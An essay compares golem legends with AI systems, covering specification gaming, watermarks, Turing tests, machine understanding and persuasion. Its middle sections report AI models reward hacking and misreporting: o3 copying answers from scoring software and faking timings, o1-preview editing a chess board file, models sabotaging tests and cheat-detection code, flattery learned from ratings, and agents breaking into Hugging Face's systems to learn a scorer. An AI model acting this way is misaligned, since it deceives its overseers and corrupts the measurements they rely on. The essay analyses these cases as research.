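A golem takes its orders in ordinary speech, and in two comic household stories from Prague it does as it is told but defeats the purpose of the order. Both stories are short chapters in *The Golem and the Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal of Prague* (Rosenberg, 2007), Curt Leviant's translation of the 1909 book. In one, the golem, Yossele, carries water for Passover, and in the other he catches fish for Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year. The harm in the stories is slight, but since the 1960s writers on computers have worried about machines with the same fault.

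### The water and the fish

Later storytellers disagree about what went wrong with the water. In *The Golem and the Passover Connection*, Katz (2008) blames the wording. The Maharal's wife is tired from preparing for the festival, so he tells the golem to do what she asks. She wants a full barrel of water in the kitchen, but she tells the golem to pour water from the bucket into the barrel, then goes to rest. The golem pours until the barrel overflows into the house. She can't stop it and runs to get her husband, who sends the golem to the study hall.

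*Qualities of the Golem*, a page on a personal website about kabbalah, gives another version. Pearl, the rabbi's wife, uses the golem while he is away, despite warnings not to. She asks it to draw water to fill a barrel but doesn't tell it when to stop, and it floods the house.

Pearl's order is better than the one in Katz's version because filling a barrel ends when the barrel is full, while pouring has no natural end. Katz's golem therefore does precisely what the words require. A servant who took Pearl literally would stop once the barrel was full, but her golem keeps repeating the action after it has completed the order, so its trouble is not that it is too literal.

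In a retelling of the fish story in the Atlanta Jewish Times, the golem fishes all day, and when someone tells it that there are too many fish, it tips the whole basket back into the lake. The golem treats the remark as a request and guesses wrongly what the speaker wants, whereas a strictly literal servant would have treated it as information and gone on fishing.

The golem of these stories is only sometimes literal-minded. According to The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew*, a review of Leviant's translation, the golem's makers gave it enough understanding to carry out direct orders. The New Atlantis describes it as perfectly reasonable "in a literal-minded way". Its missions outside the ghetto must take more judgement than filling a barrel. The flooded kitchen is a good example of the domestic comedy that The Forward lists among the book's many genres, so anyone who wants to show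 that literal obedience can be catastrophic needs a different story.

### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), took his stories from elsewhere. His main example is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. An elderly couple acquire a monkey's paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that their son has died in an accident, and that the company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear a knock in the night, and use the third wish to send his ghost away.

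Wiener also retells Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which the boy who enchanted the broom can't remember the words that stop it. He sees the same danger in all such tales, that magic gives you what you ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". He expected automation, including machines that learn, to follow instructions just as literally.

His reason lies in his definition of learning. A machine learns if it changes how it works to do better by some criterion of good performance, and somebody has to supply that criterion. In draughts this is easy, because the rules define winning. In a war game, the designers have to decide what counts as victory, and if they leave out the survival of their own side, the machine will pursue victory even if it kills everyone on that side. Wiener thought that the United States and the Soviet Union might both be considering using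 learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used such weapons, so nobody had the experience to say what the criterion should include.

Wiener also explained why asking for the wrong thing usually does little harm. People tend to pursue a wish in stages, compare each result with what they had hoped for, and turn back if it looks wrong. They lose this protection if a machine does the comparing and nobody can inspect the result until the end. He said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over when he saw a tree coming. He thought fail-safe devices were necessary but of little use against dangers nobody had recognised.

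Wiener's argument is better than the stories he uses to support it. Goethe's apprentice gives a good order but has forgotten how to cancel it. The monkey's paw is hostile, since, as Wiener himself reports, a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate. The couple could have come by £200 in many harmless ways, and nothing in a literal reading of their wish favors one that kills their son. Wiener's machine, by contrast, is indifferent. It takes whichever route scores best, and the son's life affects the choice only if the score includes it.

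The New Atlantis fairly calls the golem's part in Wiener's book "minuscule". The golem comes up in a passage on sorcery, where Wiener imagines what the Inquisition would have done two hundred years earlier to a scholar who claimed to build learning machines. The scholar's one hope would have been to convince a patron that he could make gold, as Wiener says Rabbi Loew convinced Emperor Rudolf. The golem returns in the closing lines, where Wiener calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". He is defending his title there, on the grounds that he has discussed creation by God, by people and by machines together. Neither passage mentions literal obedience, so writers who cite Wiener for the golem's literal-mindedness are citing his reading of Jacobs and Goethe.

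### McElreath's statistical golems

The evolutionary anthropologist Richard McElreath uses the golem to make this point in "The Golem of Prague", the first chapter of his textbook *Statistical Rethinking* (2016, second edition 2020). In his telling, the golem is immensely strong but has no wisdom, and it always does exactly what the rabbi who made it says. The rabbi destroys it after its clumsiness kills innocent people. McElreath compares the golem to the statistical models scientists build, which carry out their calculations faithfully without any understanding of their purpose.

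McElreath criticizes the way students learn statistics. Many courses use a flow chart that leads from a few questions about the data to the name of a test. He regards each test as a ready-made golem, built for a narrow job. Fisher's exact test, for example, suits experiments in which the researcher fixes the row and column totals of a table in advance. Researchers regularly use it when they haven't fixed those totals, and the test still produces a number.

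A regression, which fits a line to data, also carries out its instructions without regard to their purpose. Suppose an analyst uses a city's fire records to predict damage from the number of fire engines that attended. Large fires bring more engines and also do more damage, so the line slopes upwards, perhaps by £20,000 for each engine. An insurer who knows only how many engines went out can use that slope to estimate the bill. A mayor who uses it to decide how many engines to send will wrongly conclude that each one adds £20,000 of damage, and will keep them at the station. The calculation is identical in both cases, and nothing in the model records which question the analyst meant to answer.

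A regression is the purest case of obeying without understanding, because it consists of a few numbers and can't represent a purpose. McElreath therefore recommends that researchers learn to build and criticise their own models, since a model will produce results even when it is used foolishly. His comparison depends on a version of the legend in which careless instructions kill people, which doesn't happen in the water and fish stories. It also fits a regression much better than a language model, which has been trained on a vast number of texts about what people want when they ask for things.

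### The reward and the purpose

Wiener's problem is now called specification gaming. Let x be what a system does, V(x) how much good this does the people it works for, and R(x) its score on the developers' measure. The developers want the x that maximises V, but training pushes the system towards the x that maximises R. They use R as a proxy because it is easier to measure than V, and the problem arises where a higher R does not mean a higher V.

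Imagine that a developer trains a robot to fill the rabbi's barrel, which holds 100 litres. The reward is one point for every litre delivered. The household also gains one point per litre until the barrel is full, but then loses five points for every litre on the floor. If w is the number of litres, then

R(w) = w

V(w) = w, up to 100 litres

V(w) = 100 − 5(w − 100), above 100 litres

| Litres delivered | Reward, R | True value, V |
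|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | −150 |

At 150 litres, the reward is 150 and the true value is 100 − 5 × 50 = −150. The robot has its best score so far, but the household would have been better off with no water. Up to 100 litres, the two columns are identical, so a developer who tests a robot whose battery dies at 80 litres will find no fault in the reward. The fault will appear when a better battery lets the robot go past 100 litres.

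Repairing the reward is harder than it looks. If the developer caps it at 100 points, then 100 litres and 150 litres score the same, so training does not discourage the robot from overfilling the barrel. If she puts a sensor on the floor and subtracts five points for each litre it detects, a robot that leaves the sensor alone does best by stopping at 100 litres. But a robot that unplugs it can deliver 150 litres and collect 150 points. The robot could also exploit the delivery meter by repeatedly scooping the same ten litres out of the barrel and pouring them back in. Ten pours would earn 100 points but leave the barrel nine-tenths empty, whereas a golem that floods the kitchen has at least brought the water.

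Wiener saw that some aims can't be written down as rules at all, and his example was machine translation. He proposed that if one machine translates an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translates it back, the result should be recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. If a developer trained both machines together on this test alone, the machines could get full marks by leaving the English unchanged. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a similar result in a pair of networks trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. The first network had learned to hide details of the photograph in the map as a pattern nearly invisible to people, and the second could reconstruct the details from that pattern.

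For translation, Wiener proposed a human critic, an expert translator who would teach the machine as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. Training on human rankings, which Ouyang and colleagues set out in 2022, works on much the same principle. It does much to solve the problem of the monkey's paw, because raters mark down answers that ignore obvious unstated wishes. If someone asks a current chatbot how to raise £200 quickly, it will suggest selling old furniture or taking an extra shift, even if the person doesn't specify that nobody in the family should die.

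But approval is a proxy too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People like agreement, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree with them. Wiener wanted an expert linguist to check machine translations, at least for the foreseeable future.

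### Cheating on tests in 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). One task asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already worked out, and returned it as its own. The code also interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

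How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR caught it cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on a large collection of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on a smaller set of machine learning research problems. On one of those problems, it cheated every time. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the research problems because it could see the scoring code. This fits the example of the barrel, where a robot can only tamper with a meter that it can reach.

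In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them, and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games, for instance by overwriting the file that held the position of the pieces, and it won this way in 6 per cent. Wiener had written that a machine set to play for victory would ignore everything except "victory according to the rules". He assumed that the rules would hold because the draughts programs of his day could make only legal moves, but an agent that can edit files is not restricted in this way.

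*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI models cheat on standard programming tasks whose automatic tests have been altered to contradict the written description. No program can satisfy both, so a model that passes the tests has followed them instead of the description. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of these tasks. This shouldn't be read as the rate for everyday programming, where an honest solution normally exists and cheating often takes more effort than doing the work.

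By 2026 models were cheating often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR's best-known statistic, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

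An invented example shows how scoring can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the evaluators exclude the four runs in which it cheated, the rate is 3 out of 6, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the horizon is longer. METR did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so its two higher figures for that model are weak evidence of what the model can do. They do show that much of the model's apparent success on long tasks depended on whether cheating counted.

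The following month, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the agents did so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

### Misreading the order or acting against it

The golem floods the kitchen because it doesn't understand what the rabbi's wife wants. We can check whether an AI system fails for the same reason by asking it what it should have done. Suppose the robot with the barrel floods the kitchen, and its owner asks when it should have stopped. If it can't answer, nobody has managed to convey the aim to it. If it answers "at 100 litres" and floods the kitchen again the next day, it can describe the aim correctly, but something else determines what it does.

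For older systems the answer was clear. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, never finished the race, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. In training it had received images and a score, but no information about what a race is. McElreath's golems are a good comparison.

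METR argued in its 2025 report that newer models are different, because their cheating does not come from an inability to understand what users want. After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its behaviour had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no in all ten trials. Models could also explain why such behaviour was undesirable, and claimed that they would not do it. On one task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way, and o3 still cheated in most runs.

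It is reasonable to think that misreading still plays a part. Asking a model after a task whether it followed the user's intentions is a weak test of what it understood during the task. The wording makes "no" the likely answer, and a model trained on many discussions of cheating can give that answer whatever caused its earlier behaviour. People, too, are often better at judging an action afterwards than at the time. The tasks are also ambiguous. METR's research problems ask for the best possible score, and someone given those instructions in a contest might fairly wonder whether exploiting the scorer is allowed.

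The chess experiment offers some support for this. In one game, o1-preview noted that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It took the order literally, and this is the closest that anything in these experiments comes to the golem. *ImpossibleBench* provides similar evidence. Stricter instructions about what to do if the tests and the description disagreed reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from around 90 per cent to 1 per cent. If the model had been trying to pass the tests by any means, a change of wording should not have made so much difference.

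However, the note about chess also counts against the comparison. The golem with the bucket has only one reading of its order, whereas o1-preview produced a fair reading and a permissive one, then followed the permissive one. The model was more like a lawyer looking for a loophole than a servant who has missed the point, since finding a loophole requires knowing what the rule was meant to prevent.

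The reasoning a model writes before it acts is stronger evidence than the answers it gives afterwards. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), studied a model during its training on programming tasks. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and in some cases it wrote "Let's hack" before sabotaging the tests. Written reasoning is not a perfect record of how the network arrives at an action, but nobody had asked the model about honesty, so the objection to METR's interviews doesn't apply.

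*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training. As it learned to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. What the model learned from cheating depended on whether the cheating went against the developers' wishes, which would be hard to explain if the network had no representation of those wishes.

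The training procedure helps explain how a system can describe an aim and act against it. If tampering with a test scores well, training makes tampering more likely, even if the same network could write a good essay on why programmers shouldn't do it. The ability to write the essay comes mostly from training on text, while the tendency to tamper comes mainly from later training on scores, so the two may not agree. "Pursuing" an aim here means only that the aim guides what the system does across many situations, including those where it could score higher by ignoring the aim. It doesn't imply that the system has wishes or a conscience.

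This explanation also fits the results that seemed to favour misreading. A model's information about what people want influences its behaviour, and clear instructions strengthen that influence, sometimes enough to stop nearly all the cheating. In other tasks, the tendency to cheat that comes from training on scores is stronger. Misreading alone can't explain why o3 cheated after METR explicitly told it to use the intended method. On the present evidence, the golem is a fair comparison for a regression or the program in the boat race, but a misleading one for many of the recent cases.

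The difference matters most to whoever has to fix the problem. A better order is enough to correct a misreading. In Katz's story, the Maharal's wife only needed to tell the golem to stop when the barrel was full. Stricter instructions worked about as well for GPT-5 on the impossible programming tasks. But o3 cheated even with better instructions, so its developers have to do the slower work of changing the tests it can tamper with and the behaviour that its training rewards.

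## The golem cannot speak, and language models can

A language model differs most from a golem in being able to answer questions. After o3 had cheated, METR could ask it whether it had done what the user wanted. The Maharal of the Prague tales can't question his golem this way, because it takes orders but never answers. The golem's silence appears in the tradition before its housework, its rampage and even its name, since the man Rava creates in the Talmud is already silent.

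### Why Rava's man gives no answer

The Talmud tells the story to support Rava's claim that righteous people could create a world if they wished. Rava cites a verse in which Isaiah tells the people that their sins have separated them from God. He seems to reason that a person without sin would not be separated from God and could do what God does. In Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava's argument comes directly before its example, the silent man whom Rabbi Zeira returns to dust.

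A man who can't talk only partly supports Rava's claim. The New Atlantis suggests that either Rava was not perfectly righteous or righteous people can do less than he thought. The Talmud doesn't indicate which is correct, and later commentators disagreed over much the same two explanations.

Most of them started from Genesis, where God forms Adam from dust and breathes into his nostrils, and Adam becomes "a living soul". But Genesis uses the same phrase for animals. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, explained in a note included in Sefaria's *Robot in Gan Eden* that the human soul is the most fully alive because it also has understanding and speech. Onkelos, the standard Aramaic translation, renders the phrase as a speaking soul, according to Kabbalah.info. By this standard, a man of dust who can walk but not speak has received no more than an animal has.

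Shimshon ben Shmuel, an early fifteenth-century author whom Idel translates, wrote that an expert in *Sefer Yetzirah* can make a body that has vitality but still counts as dead, because its maker can't give it speech or knowledge of God. Naftali Zvi Herz wrote in a prayer book of 1560 that people know how to make a new creature but only God can make it speak. A later commentator in Sefaria's *Torah on the Town* called such a creature an animal in human form, and wondered why a learned rabbi had needed to ask whether it could count towards the ten men required for public prayer.

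The real Maharal made no golem, but he did comment on Rava's. He wrote that Rava purified himself, studied the divine names and came so close to God that he was able to create. But Rava lacked the power to give the man a speaking soul, because then he would have made his own equal, and even God can't create another God like himself. This argument seems to imply that parents can't produce speaking children, though the Maharal would presumably have replied that God supplies the child's soul.

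In his encyclopaedia entry at the Jewish Virtual Library, Scholem reports the majority view that the golem can't speak because it lacks an intellectual soul, though he notes that some sources disagree. He also thought that anyone who makes a golem is in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam. On that reading, the golem's silence shows how far its human maker falls short of God.

Idel objects that many kabbalists hoped to come closer to God and did not see themselves as competing with him. Whether the golem spoke depended on how close its maker had come. Nathan Harar, who studied in Sicily in the late thirteenth century, wrote that Rava "did not yet merit" to give his man a speaking soul, and Idel emphasizes the "yet". Isaac of Acre, probably Nathan's pupil, explained why Abraham had called his work the Book of Formation and not the Book of Creation. He said the animal soul comes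 from a world called Formation and the speaking soul from a higher one called Creation. According to Isaac, most people who use the book can reach only the lower world, but a very few, including the prophet Jeremiah, had reached the higher one.

Idel makes a good case for these two kabbalists, but they belonged to the same circle, and the other writers quoted here thought that nobody could make a golem speak. Most commentators therefore take the golem's silence to show a limit on all human makers, while Isaac takes it to show only that Rava was not as advanced as Jeremiah.

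### Jeremiah's golem

Isaac was thinking of a legend in which the golem speaks. Ben Sira, whom medieval storytellers made Jeremiah's son, wants to study *Sefer Yetzirah* alone. A heavenly voice tells him that two are better than one, so he goes to his father, and they study it together for three years. Then a man comes into being. He has the words "the Lord God is truth" on his forehead and a knife in his hand, and he scrapes away the first letter of *emet* ("truth"). In a thirteenth-century version, Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks the man why he did it.

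The golem answers with a parable. An architect built houses, cities and squares, and nobody could match his skill. Two men persuaded him to teach them his secret. Once they had learned it, they quarrelled with him, set up on their own, and charged six groats for work he had priced at a thaler. People stopped honouring him and took their commissions to them. The golem tells Jeremiah and Ben Sira that God made them in his image, and that now they have made a man like him, people will say there is no God in the world but them. It then explains how to unmake it, and they do.

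In a shorter version from the circle of Judah the Pious, a German mystic of about 1200, the golem says that God erased a letter from Adam's forehead when he wanted Adam to die. It asks to be destroyed the same way, so that people will not go astray as they did in the generation of Enosh, when idolatry began, according to Jewish tradition.

God raises no objection in this legend. The heavenly voice tells Ben Sira how to study the book successfully, but the golem forbids what he then does. Idel explains the contradiction by suggesting that someone combined a Jewish tradition in favour of studying *Sefer Yetzirah* with the Arabic tale of the sorcerer and the king. The artificial man in the Arabic book could neither talk nor think, so if Idel is right, a Jewish storyteller had the artificial man speak the king's objection.

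### Grinbaum's case for a watermark

In *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis (2022) use the story of Jeremiah's golem to argue that AI companies should mark the text their systems produce. In their version, the golem warns that a man who meets another in the street "will not know whether you made them or God made them". They conclude that blurring the line between people and machines is wrong in itself. On practical grounds, they add that readers shouldn't trust a machine-written article as they would trust a journalist's, and that a teacher learns little about a student's thinking from an essay that software produced.

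Grinbaum and Adomaitis credit the line about the street to the French biophysicist Henri Atlan, and it isn't in any of the versions Idel translates. In those versions, people know that Jeremiah and Ben Sira made the new man, and the danger is that they will worship the two men for it. A watermark would not help with that, and might make it worse, because Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest encoding the name of the AI system or its manufacturer in the text, which would show people whom to admire. The medieval parable is closer to the complaint of translators and illustrators that AI companies learned from their work and then undercut their prices.

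The case for labelling machine-written text doesn't depend on the legend. The proposed labelling method comes from the "Bible code", a supposed set of messages in Genesis found by taking letters at equal intervals. Researchers discredited the code by finding equally impressive messages in *War and Peace*. But a language model could put a real pattern of this kind into its output, for instance by placing the letter "o" at every sixty-fourth character.

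A short calculation shows how reliable such a mark would be. About 6 per cent of the characters in English prose, counting spaces, are the letter "o". A passage of 640 characters, or roughly a hundred words, has ten positions that are 64 characters apart. The chance that a human writer happens to put an "o" in all ten is

0.06¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³

The pattern could begin at any of 64 places, so the chance of a false alarm is about 64 times that, or 4 in 100 billion. The mark is easy to recognise but also easy to destroy. Adding one letter moves every later "o" by one place, and rewriting the passage removes the pattern. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want ordinary readers to be able to find the mark without a secret key, but the lack of a key also lets anyone forge it.

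A statistical watermark can survive light editing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method in which a hidden rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model picks each token, and the software makes the green ones slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who doesn't know the rule will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of √200 / 2, or about 7. A text with 140 is 40 / 7.07 = 5.7 standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred million texts. Changing a dozen words barely affects the result. Google uses a related method for its Gemini models, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-detectable form. People who run a freely available model on their own computers can still leave the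 watermark out.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe a man who talked to a chatbot that imitated his dead girlfriend. He already knew it was a machine, so a watermark would not have helped. They accept that people respond emotionally even to systems they know are machines, and that marking the text won't stop a chatbot from manipulating anyone.

### Zeira's test and Turing's

Alan Turing proposed the most famous test of machine conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) compares this test with the barrier of speech in the Talmud, because in both cases an artificial being would have to talk like a person to pass.

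Zeira's test resembles Turing's, but Zeira could see a complete human body, and the man gave himself away only by failing to answer. Turing hid the machine's body so that the judge had only the conversation to go on. Rava's man could therefore pass for human anywhere until someone spoke to him, while a language model can pass only where nobody expects to see a body.

Zeira also draws a riskier conclusion than Turing's judge does, because a man who was deaf or could not speak would have failed the test too, and Zeira would have told him to return to his dust. In the account of one commentator in Sefaria's *Torah on the Town*, this mistake would have been harmless. He thinks that Zeira knew which letter combinations produce a man who is complete except for speech, and silently recited them backwards, which destroys a creature that a person made with letters but has no effect on one that God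 made.

For most of the time since 1950, machines failed Turing's test as plainly as Rava's man failed Zeira's. Jones and Bergen reported a clear pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants were students and people recruited online. In each round, a judge held two typed conversations at the same time, one with another participant and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers told some of the language models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

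| System | Told to play a character? | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Judges had to choose which of the two was human, so a score of 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 means they recognised the real person only 27 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without a character to play, because judges were then right 64 per cent of the time.

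The lowest scores in the table are a reason for some caution about what the test measures. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, did slightly better than GPT-4o. The most likely reason is that judges were looking for the helpful, polished manner of a modern chatbot, which ELIZA lacks. A few lines of instruction about slang and shyness also doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more intelligent.

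Software is better than people at telling language models' writing from human writing. Later in 2025, Pagan and colleagues published *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, in which they had nine language models write replies to social media posts. Programs trained to tell these from human replies were right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and emotional tone was one of the main clues. A verdict on any single message is far from certain, but the models' writing still differs from people's in ways that a judge in a five-minute chat tends to miss.

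In the Mishnah, the law code that the Talmud discusses, "golem" can also mean an uncultivated person, and one passage lists seven ways in which this golem, who can talk, differs from a wise person. For example, the wise person doesn't interrupt or rush to answer, asks relevant questions, replies to the point, and says "I have not heard" when he hasn't. The golem does the opposite. These traits are a better test of a chatbot than whether it sounds human. Current models usually answer to the point but are less reliable about admitting what they don't know.

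### Does fluent speech show understanding?

The commentators who said that the golem can't speak because it has no intellect assumed that speech requires intellect. If they were right, a machine that talks fluently must have something like an intellect. Sceptics about language models reject this assumption and hold that a machine can produce good sentences without understanding them.

The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument that a computer can use language without understanding it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules to match the shapes with other shapes and passes those back, and they are excellent answers. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand any of the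 Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program only does what he does in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. The room is the reverse of Grimm's golem, which understands most of what people tell it but can't speak.

A common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

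Much of the argument's force comes from how easily we can picture Searle at work. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. If Searle did one every second without sleeping, he would take over 6,000 years to produce the first word of his reply. This doesn't refute him, since he would still be doing the same calculation. But the argument depends on our sharing his intuition about what the process could understand, and few of us have reliable intuitions about a process on that scale.

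Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues raised a similar doubt about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by probability. They argued that a model trained only on text learns which words tend to go together, but has no access to what people use the words to talk about. When we read its output, we supply the meaning, because we are used to words coming from a person. Grinbaum and Adomaitis take the same view, which is awkward for them. They say that a language model's advice to shut it down would be meaningless, but Jeremiah's golem is worth listening to because it understands the danger before its makers do.

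In their paper, Bender and Gebru claimed that language models stitch words together without any inner model of their subject, and that whatever goes on inside them has no connection with the world. Researchers can now consider these two claims separately.

Experiments on the internal activity of networks provide evidence against the first claim. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without supplying the rules or any description of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's next moves were mostly legal for the altered board.

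Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found comparable structure in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. When it wrote rhyming couplets, it often chose the rhyme before starting the second line. A system that only chose a likely next word would not need to identify Texas as an intermediate step or choose a rhyme in advance.

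Sceptics can answer that such findings are patchy. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks gave almost perfect directions, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from them contained roads that couldn't exist. When the researchers forced detours on around 1 per cent of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. The result shows that a network can give excellent directions for ordinary journeys without having learned an accurate map of the city. It doesn't show that a large model is equally confused about Manhattan, because these networks were small and had seen only routes.

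The second claim is harder to test. Searle would say that the pattern for Texas is just another symbol, which the network connects to other symbols but never to the place. But most people who have never been to Texas also know it from words and pictures, and they understand the question about Dallas well enough. The experiments can't settle whether a model experiences anything when it answers, so if understanding requires experience, they can't settle whether it understands.

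The first claim matters more in practice, and it is now wrong as a general description of language models. They have working internal models of some subjects and only superficial competence in others. People often hesitate or phrase things clumsily when they are out of their depth, but a language model can be equally articulate in both cases, so users can't judge its competence by its fluency.

### What a silent servant can't do

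Jeremiah's golem only talks, and by talking it persuades a prophet to give up three years of work. The golem of Prague is strong but cannot speak. People who picture artificial intelligence as the Prague golem will naturally think of strength and damage, and are likely to overlook what a machine can do by conversation alone.

Language models can change people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI systems with some of the best human persuaders available. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The advantage may be smaller in ordinary life, where people haven't agreed to take part in an experiment and can close the door on a canvasser or shut the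 laptop. But canvassers are a demanding comparison, because persuading strangers to give money is their job.

An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain this advantage. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Talking with a model was between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message written by the same model, so if the message moved opinion by 7 points on a 100-point scale, the conversation moved it by about 10. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and figures, although the most persuasive versions also got more of them wrong. Training a model to persuade raised its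 effect by up to 51 per cent, more than tailoring arguments to the individual did.

Language models can also explain things, which makes them far more useful than a servant who fetches water. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues tested this with 194 Harvard physics students. Each student studied one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor that the course staff had carefully set up. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

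A model's explanations of itself deserve less trust than its explanations of physics. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude add 36 and 59, they found that one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had learned how people explain addition from human texts, separately from learning how to add. In a later paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, correctly detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A model's account of its own workings is therefore sometimes connected with them, but it is a poor substitute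 for examining the network directly.

Negotiation requires a machine to respond to what the other side says, and even simple systems have learned some negotiating tactics. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention a 2017 experiment in which two programs learned to bargain with each other in English. Without anyone teaching them to, they began to feign interest in items that had no value to them so that they could concede them later.

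A machine that can bargain can also be talked into bad deals. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, setting prices and dealing with customers by message. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods, and it sold them metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

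## The word "truth" on the golem's forehead

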